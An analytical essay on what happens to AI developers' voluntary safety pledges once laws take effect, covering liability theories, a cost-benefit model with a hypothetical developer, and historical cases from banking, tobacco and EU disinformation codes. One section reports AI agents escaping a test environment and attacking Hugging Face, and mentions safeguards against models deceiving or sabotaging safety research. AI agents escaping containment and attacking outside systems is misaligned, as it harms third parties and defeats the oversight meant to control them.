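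Dropping a safety practice without notice can make a company's legal position worse. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway posted a watchman at a crossing in Cleveland although no law required one. The watchman gave no warning, and a train hit a truck carrying a passenger who knew about him. The court found that the railway had led travellers to rely on the watchman and so owed a duty to those who did. By the same reasoning, a hospital that did less checking of its own because it knew a developer used outside testers has a stronger claim if nobody told it the developer had stopped using them.

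Causation is the hardest thing to prove. The injured person has to show that outside testers would probably have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. Negligence claims against AI developers are also new. One such case accused OpenAI of failing to warn users about ChatGPT's design, and McGuireWoods (2025) called the theories in it untested.

### When a company can be fined for breaking its own framework

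SB 53's fines for breaking a safety framework apply even if nobody was hurt or misled. The attorney general only has to show what the developer's framework required at the time and that the developer didn't follow it. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

If a developer has copied a promise of outside testing from its pledge into its framework, that promise remains enforceable after the pledge ends, until the developer revises the framework. The developer can also weaken the promise in advance with words such as "where appropriate".

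The first public dispute over the rule was about ambiguous wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with that rating from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

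OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found none. It admitted the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. OpenAI itself had said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

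If OpenAI's reading is right, it broke no rule; otherwise, its safety report in effect changed the framework for one model when the change was convenient. The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide, because only the attorney general can enforce the rule. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The allegation shows how easily an unclear framework can produce a dispute, but it has not established what SB 53 requires.

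### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two lawsuits followed, and neither depends on the White House pledge.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought the private suit, which is not a class action, in San Francisco in a complaint dated 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST also cites a state law, in effect since January, under which a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks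 court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further attacks. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, so the court may first have to decide whether a nonprofit that was not the target can also sue. If it can, the claim won't depend on a pledge, because breaking into a computer is illegal whether or not the intruder promised to test its models.

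California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

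The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can sue without showing that anyone lost money, but a private person can sue only if they have lost money or property. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

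Such a claim is about the difference between what a company says and what it does, so any developer that quietly ends a practice could face one. The law also covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so it can be used to enforce a statute that has no penalties of its own. LawAI expects California to use it this way to enforce the state's rules on disclosing training data.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, in this case the safety of computers connected to the internet. This part of the suit does not depend on any statement by OpenAI, so a better-worded promise would not have prevented it. In a separate suit, a Hawaii resident has tried to use nuisance law to revive an abandoned pledge. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until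 the company restores its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. That request is much more ambitious, because a court would have to find both that the products are a nuisance and that restoring this promise is the right remedy.

According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation. Each fine would be far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how many violations the court counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

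OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state still has to prove its allegations.

### Larkfield stops its outside testing

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that pledged outside testing "until a law on AI safety takes effect", cancels its testing contract on 1 January, when such a law takes effect but doesn't require outside testing. It releases a new model in March. The model has a fault of the kind the testers used to look for, and in June that fault injures a patient at a clinic that uses the model.

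In one scenario, Larkfield announces on 1 January that outside experts will no longer test its models, tells its customers and corrects its website. In the other, it says nothing and leaves its promise that "independent experts test every model" on its website.

| Claim | Larkfield announced the change | Larkfield said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Fails for people who bought after the announcement | Strong |
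| EU rule on codes | Fails | Strong, if Larkfield still says it is bound by the pledge |
| Securities fraud | Very weak | Possible, if investors can prove recklessness and a loss |
| Contract that requires outside testing | Survives | Survives |
| Negligence | Survives | Survives, and is stronger if the clinic relied on the testing |
| Framework that promises outside testing, under a law like SB 53 | Survives until Larkfield changes the framework itself | Survives |

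A clear announcement that the pledge has ended defeats the claims that depend on a false impression and leaves the others mostly intact. If Larkfield instead announced that it was "moving from voluntary commitments to legally required safety standards", the statement could be deceptive even if it were true, because many customers would assume that the outside testing had become compulsory.

Larkfield could also delete the old promise from its website and say nothing. New customers, who never saw the promise, would then have a much weaker deception claim, but the clinic might still argue that Larkfield should have told it about the change. The law that now applies to Larkfield adds another risk because it requires a safety report with each model. If someone copies last year's paragraph about outside testers into the March report, Larkfield will have made a false statement in a document that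 a government inspector reads.

These claims depend little on whether the new law really ended the pledge. If Larkfield left the old promise on its website after the testing stopped, it misled new buyers about the product, even if it read the pledge's end clause correctly. It did not mislead them if it told everyone plainly that the testing had stopped, even if it misread the clause.

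## Predicting whether firms keep practices the law does not require

Once a pledge has ended, a company is free to keep or drop a practice unless a contract or older law requires it. An outsider can often predict the choice by estimating what the practice is worth to the company, what it costs, and how other people would react if the company dropped it.

### A rule for one measure at a time

A company keeps a measure as long as

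private benefit + expected cost of dropping it > price

The private benefit is what the company gains from the measure itself, such as finding faults before its customers do. The expected loss from dropping the measure comes from other people's reactions, such as lost sales, lawsuits or a stricter law, each weighted by its probability. Keeping the measure takes money, staff and time. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers in which safety precautions cost money and slow a developer down, so a careful company can lose to a careless one.

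The rule doesn't include the public's safety, which affects the company's choice only if someone rewards the company for protecting it or punishes the company for failing to.

Larkfield, the invented developer, has three measures that its new law does not require. The figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Measure | Price | Private benefit | Cost of dropping it before the law | Cost of dropping it after the law | Result |
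|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 250 | 400 | 150 | 50 | Larkfield keeps it |
| Labels on AI-made images | 40 | 10 | 60 | 15 | Larkfield drops it after the law |
| Testing by outside experts | 900 | 0 | 1,200 | 400 | Larkfield drops it after the law |

Larkfield keeps the rewards because their private benefit alone exceeds their cost, so it would pay for them even if nobody outside the company cared. It drops the labels, even though they cost very little, because hardly anyone would miss them. Their total value to the company falls from 70 to 25, which is less than their cost of 40.

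Whether Larkfield keeps outside testing depends entirely on how others would react if it stopped. Before the law, dropping the tests would have raised the chance of strict legislation by five percentage points. Such legislation would cost Larkfield $16 million, so the expected loss was $800,000. Larkfield also expected to lose $300,000 in sales and $100,000 in legal claims, for a total of $1.2 million. After the law, dropping the tests raises the chance of further legislation by only one point, an expected loss of $160,000. With $200,000 in lost sales and $40,000 in legal claims, the total falls to $400,000.

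The same rule explains why companies often scale back a practice instead of ending it. Suppose a two-day test costs $60,000 and prevents $250,000 of that $400,000 loss, because most customers ask whether outsiders tested the model but few ask for how long. Larkfield will pay for the two-day test but won't spend another $840,000 on the full programme to avoid the remaining $150,000 loss.

No company fills in such a table precisely, and an outsider's figures will be rougher still. The rule is most useful for finding the guess on which the prediction depends. Predicting whether firms will keep outside testing depends mostly on estimating how legislators would react, which isn't necessary for the rewards.

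### The threat of regulation after a law has passed

In Segerson and Miceli's model, as in most economic accounts of costly voluntary measures, firms do more when a law is more likely. Once the law passes, firms can no longer prevent it, so the threat of legislation gives them a reason to keep a measure the law does not require only if dropping it would make another law more likely.

A first law can make a second one more or less likely. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, campaigners must pay to organise before they can lobby. If organising is very expensive, firms face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, firms would have to do so much to keep campaigners out of politics that they don't try. Firms therefore make voluntary efforts to prevent a law only when the cost of organising is between these extremes.

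After a narrow AI law passes, further lobbying may become harder because campaigners run out of money and legislators move on to other subjects. But the law can also make lobbying easier by creating a permanent office and a supply of incident reports. New York's amended RAISE Act creates both, so a developer there has more reason to fear a second law than it would under a statute that no office administers.

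Montana provides some evidence of what happens without a threat. Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic releases per dollar of goods shipped were converging across American states, except in Montana, where they had not fallen. They cautiously suggested that the public there was still unable to organise. This is weak evidence for a general claim because it comes from one state, and firms there had never faced the threat, whereas a company after a handover used to face one.

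Companies have a reason to keep some voluntary practices after a law passes, because modest voluntary programmes reduced the demand for strict regulation in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the experiments covered six environmental issues. The effect also appeared among activists and officials, so it is less likely to be due to voters' inattention.

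The result applies only partly to handovers, because the experiments tested how people respond when companies adopt a programme, not when they drop one. Dropping a programme may not revive the demand for regulation, since people may not notice that a company has cancelled a testing contract. The experiments also found that modest programmes were enough, which suggests that a company could keep a light version, as Larkfield does with its two days, and still reduce the pressure for a law.

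The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose ten developers would each lose $16 million from a stricter law, and the chance of that law rises by one percentage point if Larkfield stops testing. Stopping would add $1.6 million to the industry's expected losses, well above the $900,000 price of the tests, but only $160,000 of that would fall on Larkfield. The ten companies together would be better off if Larkfield kept testing, but Larkfield saves money by stopping and relying on the other nine.

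Segerson and Miceli found that this kind of free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can prevent legislation under more conditions if they coordinate. A joint pledge is a form of coordination, so when it ends, each company again considers only its own share of the loss. This is a reason to expect companies to roll back practices faster after a joint pledge ends than after a single company's promise ends, unless they replace the pledge with another agreement.

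### The legal minimum, safe harbours and compliance work

A law also changes what customers ask for. Before it passes, a hospital choosing between two AI developers might ask what each has promised to do about safety. Afterwards, it may ask only whether they comply with the law, and both can say yes even if one has never tested beyond the legal minimum. Larkfield's outside tests then win it fewer sales, although they find as many faults as before.

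A legal standard's effect on buyers matters most for practices they can't judge themselves. A customer can see whether an image carries a label, but has to rely on someone else to confirm that a model's weights are secure. That customer can easily rely on the legal standard instead of comparing firms' practices itself.

A *safe harbour*, a rule that treats a firm as compliant if it follows stated steps, can further weaken the incentive to take extra precautions. Without one, a company that obeys the statute can still lose a negligence case, so extra precautions give it some protection. Suppose outside testing reduces Larkfield's expected damages by $600,000 a year. Together with the $400,000 from other reactions, that would be enough for Larkfield to keep the tests. If the new law then protects any developer that completes a listed set of internal checks, outside testing no longer saves Larkfield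 the $600,000, and the company drops it.

A badly designed safe harbour can even make an unlisted measure harmful to the company. Outside testers may find a fault that Larkfield would not otherwise have known about. Larkfield must then pay for a repair or risk a lawsuit in which its own records prove that it knew. If the law would have protected it without the test, Larkfield saves money by not testing.

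Compliance work makes voluntary practices harder to keep up because it takes time from the staff who run them. A developer may have only a few people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If they spend four months on a report that the law requires, the developer must delay a product or hire scarce specialists to run the voluntary programme as well. The budget for outside testing may stay the same while the people who used to choose the testers and read their findings are busy with compliance.

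This pressure should be greatest in smaller companies and in the first year, when the company is writing new procedures. It can fade once staff have built a system for recording tests, because the legal report and the voluntary programme may share that system, making the voluntary programme cheaper to run than it was before the law.

### The incentive to publish less

California and New York can fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which makes specific promises more believable but also financially riskier to make.

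Suppose Larkfield releases six models a year under a law like California's and plans three weeks of outside testing for each. Each time, there is a 10% chance that the testers finish late and Larkfield releases the model anyway. If Larkfield promises three weeks in its framework and is fined the maximum of $1 million for every breach, its expected fines are $600,000 a year. If it promises "appropriate external assessment" instead, they are close to zero. Larkfield can therefore save about $600,000 a year by rewording its framework, without changing its testing.

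At first the public loses only information. The greater danger comes later, when Larkfield wants to cut costs. Going from three weeks to two days would have broken the old promise or forced Larkfield to publish and justify a revision. Under the vague wording, two days may count as "appropriate", and Larkfield doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the change. Anyone comparing frameworks from year to year should therefore treat the loss of a number, a deadline or a named tester as an early warning, even if the company says its practice hasn't changed.

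The model by Han and colleagues gives a more hopeful account of penalties that apply only to those who promise. In it, two developers may agree to take precautions, and a developer that agrees and then cheats may face a penalty that slows it down. One that refuses can take risks without penalty. Refusing still has a disadvantage, because a developer that is willing to commit will also race without precautions if its rival refuses.

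The model has three zones, which depend on how many times faster a careless developer works (*s*) and the probability that carelessness ends in a disaster that wipes out its gains (*r*). If *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose safety without any agreement. If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between the two, safety is best for the group, but each developer is tempted to be careless. If a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast, this middle zone runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments with penalties improved safety in the middle zone more than penalties alone did, and avoided punishing risk-taking in the zone where it benefited the group.

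Two of the model's assumptions make its result less reassuring. Its developers promise safety either completely or not at all, so they cannot make a vague promise. They also promise safety to each other on condition that the other does the same, whereas an American safety framework binds the developer that wrote it whatever its rivals do, so a developer that weakens its framework loses nothing from its rivals' response. The group's interest in the model is also based on the developers' own gains and losses, so it is a poor guide to the interests of people a disaster would injure.

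### When a fine replaces a sense of obligation

Some people keep a promise because breaking it would be wrong, and a penalty can weaken that motive, an effect usually called *crowding out*. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

The economists recorded late arrivals at ten private centres for four weeks. They then introduced a fine at six of them, chosen at random, and used the other four for comparison. A parent who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, while a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the centres cancelled the fine, and the economists kept counting for another four. Averaging their results across the centres gives these figures for late arrivals per centre per week:

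| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. It rose slightly more in the last four weeks, but chance could explain that rise.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. Their contract had no clause on it, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Parents concluded from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. In the second explanation, the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher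 who stayed late as generous and held back from exploiting her, but once the extra time had a price, they felt free to buy it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe this as the fine crowding out the parents' earlier social motives.

The information explanation transfers to companies more easily than the norms explanation, because it assumes only self-interest. A developer under a vague pledge may not know how the government would respond if it stopped outside testing. Under a law that sets fines for some omissions and ignores others, it can predict the response fairly well. The norms explanation depends on people who would feel guilty. A company employs such people, but its finance department was probably weighing costs long before any fine existed.

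The Haifa fine also differs from a narrower law because it applied to lateness, the behavior that increased, whereas a narrower law usually sets no fine for the measures it leaves out. The fine was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough one would reduce lateness. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weak penalties on required measures than about what happens to measures the law does not require. When a French city later introduced a fine, lateness had fallen after a year. The city charged more for longer delays and for parents with higher incomes, explained the fine by the burden on staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a small payment was the worst they faced. Because the scheme differed from Haifa's in several ways, it is hard to say which of them reduced lateness.

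Repealing an AI law probably does not legally revive a pledge, and the last four weeks in Haifa, after the day-care fine was removed, suggest that it may not revive the old habits either. Four weeks is a short time, but the parents had needed only about that long to adjust to the fine.

### What keeps an unrequired practice going

Past spending is one of the most reliable reasons a firm keeps a practice, because the rule counts only the money the firm could still save by dropping it. Suppose $30,000 of the $40,000 cost of Larkfield's labels went to building software that is now finished. Running the labels costs the other $10,000, which is less than the $25,000 they are still worth after the law, so Larkfield keeps them.

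Companies can also commit themselves in ways that do not involve equipment. Maxwell and colleagues give two examples: selling an environmental group the right to dictate how a firm logs its forests, and advertising a practice so heavily that the firm's image depends on it. An AI developer that markets itself as the careful choice has done something like the advertising example. It would lose more by dropping outside tests than a rival known for speed would.

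Customers can replace the pressure that a law has removed by writing a practice into their contracts. Insurers can also replace it, and have a reason to because they pay for accidents. If an insurer reduced Larkfield's premium by $600,000 in return for outside tests, the private benefit of testing would rise from zero to $600,000. Together with the $400,000 from other reactions, that exceeds the $900,000 cost, so Larkfield would continue. The discount must be for the specific practice, because a discount for "complying with applicable AI law" would not reward anything beyond the legal minimum.

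Boycotts may become more important once legislation no longer seems likely. In Egorov and Harstad's model, activists who cannot turn to a public regulator are willing to keep up a costly boycott to make a company regulate itself. When there is a regulator, they boycott to bring about regulation. Activists are in a position similar to the first when a legislature has just passed a narrow AI law and has no plans for another. But boycotts depend on buyers who can see the practice and switch to another product, so they are more likely to protect image labels than insider-threat programmes.

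Staff can preserve a practice for a time even when a cost-benefit calculation favors dropping it. Engineers who joined a company to do safety work may refuse to release an untested model, or resign and explain why. They protect the practice best when they still run it and can delay a release. That protection weakens if they leave, or if the company moves them to a compliance team whose job is to satisfy the statute.

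A law can also strengthen voluntary promises by putting companies under closer observation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that do so. Short and Toffel looked at whether these sites then improved their compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

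Short says in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an account of the research for general readers, that activists can serve as "another source of surveillance". Another scholar, Salzman, points out in the same account that heavy penalties do improve compliance. Short and Toffel likewise concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

Those results are stronger evidence for inspection than for the survival of practices the law does not require. The sites had promised to police their own compliance with legal duties, which inspectors were checking anyway. Regulators also choose which sites to watch, so the closely watched ones may have differed in other ways. Someone inspecting an AI company who asks only for the legally required report may never learn that the company has stopped using outside testers. An inspector who visits, talks to the safety staff and asks how they reached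 their conclusions is more likely to notice. California's SB 53 relies mostly on documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, so it will probably affect unrequired practices less than the factory evidence might suggest.

### Signs that a measure is likely to lapse

The first sign in this table deserves the most weight, because a measure that pays for itself can survive all the others.

| Sign | Where an outsider can look |
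|---|---|
| The benefit goes to the public and not to the company or its customers | Whether companies that never signed the pledge do it anyway |
| The company pays for it again with each model | Contracts, staffing and release schedules |
| Outsiders cannot see whether it has stopped, or how thorough it is | Whether anyone other than the company publishes the results |
| The company adopted it while a particular bill was under discussion | The date of the promise and the legislative calendar |
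| The company did it poorly while the pledge was in force | Earlier reports and independent scores |
| A safe harbour lists other steps and omits it | The text of the law |
| The staff who ran it now work on compliance | Job titles, departures and advertisements for new staff |
| A number or a named tester has disappeared from the framework | Older versions of the document |
| No customer or insurer asks for it by name | Purchasing terms and insurance conditions |

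These signs suggest that long, independent testing is among the parts of the 2023 White House pledge most likely to be weakened. Developers pay for it with every model, it can delay a release, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Developers will most likely shorten the tests but describe them in similar terms. They are much more likely to keep bounties for security flaws, because a stolen model or a data leak hurts them directly. Rewards for reporting bias or other unsafe behaviour are less likely to last than security bounties, since a company can often leave such faults unfixed without losing money.

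## What happened when earlier industry codes gave way to law

British banks, American cigarette makers, online platforms in the EU and European carmakers all made voluntary promises on subjects that laws later covered. Each law left out something different, and the firms reacted differently, so these cases help test predictions based only on incentives.

### Refunds for bank transfer fraud in Britain

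In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as an investment firm. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Banks had no general duty to refund these losses because the victims had approved the payments.

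In 2018 the PSR brought the industry and consumer representatives together to write a voluntary code. It took effect on 28 May 2019, according to BCLP's *Authorised Push Payment Scams*. The PSR's *The Contingent Reimbursement Model CRM Code* describes the code as meant to assure customers that they would get their money back if they had acted appropriately. The code set no maximum refund and no deadline for reporting a scam, and it covered transfers between two accounts at the same bank. By 2022 it applied to about 90% of relevant payments.

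The code closed on 7 October 2024, the day the mandatory scheme began, so nobody had to argue about whether the law had triggered its end. The law requires much of what the code promised but leaves four gaps:

- Banks must refund no more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The PSR's defence, in FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement*, was that the lower limit still covered more than 99% of claims.
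- Victims must report the scam within 13 months.
- Banks may keep back up to £100 of each claim, except from customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.
- The scheme covers payments through two systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. A transfer within one bank uses neither, so the law does not require a refund.

The law goes further than the code on other points. It binds every firm that offers the relevant accounts, including those that never signed the code. A bank normally has five business days to pay, instead of the fifteen the code allowed. The bank that received the stolen money must bear half the cost, which gives it a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts.

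Suppose a careful customer called Helen, who does not count as vulnerable, loses money to a scam. The table shows what she could expect in four situations if her bank does only what the code or the law requires.

| Helen's loss | Under the code | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| £120,000 from a signatory bank, reported after two months | £120,000 | Up to £85,000 |
| The same loss, reported after 15 months | £120,000 | Nothing |
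| £10,000 sent to another account at the same signatory bank | £10,000 | Nothing |
| £10,000 from a bank that never signed, sent to a different bank | Nothing guaranteed | At least £9,900 |

Banks that had signed the code have continued to refund some of what the law does not cover. Frontier Economics found that they refunded an average of 37% of the value above the £85,000 limit. At that rate, Helen would recover about £13,000 of the £35,000 that the law does not protect. Individual firms' refunds ranged from nothing to nearly everything above the limit.

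The code's former signatories also remained more generous on ordinary claims. After the law took effect, individual signatories refunded between 48% and 94% of confirmed losses, while firms that had never signed refunded between 21% and 45%. Non-signatories deducted an excess in 93% of cases and signatories in 53%. Part of the difference reflects how firms record claims and which scams their customers fall for, but it suggests that signatories kept habits they had formed under the code.

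Published refund rates vary widely because they count different losses.

| Losses counted | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Losses at code signatories, 2023 | 68% | No matching figure |
| Losses at other firms, 2023, excluding TSB | 17% | No matching figure |
| All confirmed losses, whether or not the law covers them | 54% | 65% |
| The regulator's first-year comparison | 66% | 88% |

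The last row comes from PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, whose 88% excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. That matters because only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims that PSR (2026) counted in the first 18 months were in scope. Frontier Economics' figures, which rise from 54% to 65%, are a better measure of the change because they include losses outside the scheme in both periods.

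The second row excludes TSB because it ran its own refund guarantee, although it never signed the code. Including it raises the non-signatories' rate from 17% to 48%. A single firm's promise could therefore protect its customers better than the joint code protected customers of some other banks.

The law also seems to have prevented fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams through Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. This pattern fits the new rule on sharing costs, which gave the largest incentive to the firms with the most fraud to prevent.

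The law applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare. Banks told its researchers that they had already planned some of their new defences. Criminals also appear to have shifted some scams to international transfers, which the law does not cover. Losses from these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the law caused that whole increase, and scams not yet reported have fallen as much as reported ones, its net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year.

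The 13-month deadline may prove to be the most expensive gap in the scheme's coverage. Victims of investment fraud can take 18 months on average to report it, according to figures from a claims firm that Frontier Economics cites, so many would miss the deadline. The evaluation covered only the scheme's first 12 months, so its data could not include anyone who had missed it.

### The American cigarette code

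In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. The FTC then moved to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements. That spring, nine cigarette makers announced their own advertising code, which Time called a clear attempt to forestall or soften the FTC's controls.

The code was strict on paper. *Decision and Aftermath*, a thesis by Pontius (1966), reproduces its full text. An independent administrator had to approve advertising before companies could use it. They could not advertise in programmes or publications aimed mainly at people under 21, show athletes smoking, or suggest that smoking was essential to success or sexual attraction. Models had to be at least 25 and look it. Health claims needed scientific support or a disclaimer, unless the administrator thought them immaterial. The administrator could charge a company up to $100,000 for each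 violation.

The law that followed left out nearly all of the industry code, including its rules on young people and its advance checks. The US *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required companies to print one sentence on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The maximum fine was $10,000, a tenth of what the code's administrator could impose.

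The Act also blocked stronger rules. It barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertising if the packs carried the warning. This stopped the FTC from requiring the warnings it had planned for every advertisement, though it could still act against deceptive advertisements. The Act did put a warning on every pack, including those of companies outside the code.

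Lorillard, one of the nine signatories, left the tobacco industry's advertising code in the last week of March 1966, less than three months after the labelling law took effect. The code survived in name, but Richards, Tye and Fischer found in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* that companies regularly broke its main provisions and "quietly dismantled" its enforcement soon after adopting it. A 1990 revision omitted enforcement altogether. Meanwhile, the industry kept citing the code as a reason for governments not to regulate its marketing.

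Lorillard may have left the code because the promise had served its political purpose, or because the company wanted to advertise tar figures. By the end of 1965 the cigarette companies had a law that protected them from compulsory warnings in advertisements until July 1969, so they had less to gain from a strict code. Then, on 25 March 1966, the FTC told them that they could state how much tar and nicotine their smoke contained. Such claims had been a profitable way to sell cigarettes, and the code allowed them only on conditions that its administrator controlled. Within days of leaving, Lorillard was reportedly preparing an advertising campaign based on tar figures.

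That reversal by the FTC also undid an older voluntary agreement. In 1960 the agency had persuaded the industry to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels, and the companies mostly complied for six years, according to a history published by the FTC. A regulator can therefore weaken a pledge by changing its position, even when no law has replaced the pledge. In 1970 the companies made a new, non-binding pledge to use the FTC's ratings in their advertising. Measured tar and nicotine fell by about 40% between 1967 and 1981, but smokers of weaker cigarettes often inhale more deeply, so the health gain was smaller than one would expect from that figure.

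The code may have had little effect even before the law. Pontius examined cigarette advertising up to 1965 and concluded that the code had failed to change the advertising's main thrust. Richards and colleagues do not date the end of enforcement precisely enough to show whether the law hastened it. The clearer loss came from Congress's ban on stronger rules, which blocked a public measure that the FTC was about to impose.

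The ban on advertising rules was due to expire in July 1969, though. As that date approached, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to stop radio and television stations from carrying cigarette commercials. Congress then passed a stronger law, which President Nixon signed in 1970. It required a sterner warning on packs and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* describes. The companies had kept regulation narrow for about five years.

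### The EU's disinformation code

The EU brought its disinformation code into the enforcement system of an existing law, the Digital Services Act, rather than replacing the code with a separate law. Companies knew about the change well in advance and could revise their promises before it happened.

In June 2022, 34 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, signed a strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation. Its 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, included cutting off advertising income from disinformation, labelling political advertisements, giving researchers access to data, and working with independent fact-checkers. Each signatory chose which measures applied to its services, so signing did not necessarily commit it to all 128.

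The Digital Services Act sets broader duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose, including to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The Act does not require them to hire fact-checkers. In February 2025 the European Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July 2025. Signing remained voluntary, but independent auditors would now check each year whether the large platforms had kept the commitments they made.

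The companies filed new lists of commitments in January 2025, before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, compared these lists with those from 2022 and found that the large platforms and search engines had dropped 31% of the measures, including some on fact-checking and political advertising. Google told the Commission that month that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's ranking and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

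The timing fits companies' incentive to promise less once breaking a promise can lead to penalties. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can consider how well a company has followed the code when judging whether it has done enough about its risks, although breaking the code does not itself breach the Act.

The 31% drop is in the number of measures platforms promised, so it is weak evidence of how much work they stopped. Suppose a platform had signed up to 100 measures and carried out 50. If it now commits to 69 and, with auditors watching, carries out 60, the public gets ten more working measures than before. If it had originally carried out 90, the same change would leave the public with 30 fewer. To know which happened, we would need evidence of what each platform did before 2025, and the companies' own reports under the code were often too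 vague to provide it.

Google seems to have done little to carry out the promise it dropped, because fact-checks did not determine how it ranked search results or videos. In June 2025, however, it announced that it would stop showing the fact-check summaries that users had seen with some search results. That change applied worldwide, so European law is at most part of the reason for it.

American politics is another plausible cause. In January 2025, as President Trump returned to office, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the Digital Services Act does not apply. Companies were reconsidering fact-checking for reasons unrelated to European audits.

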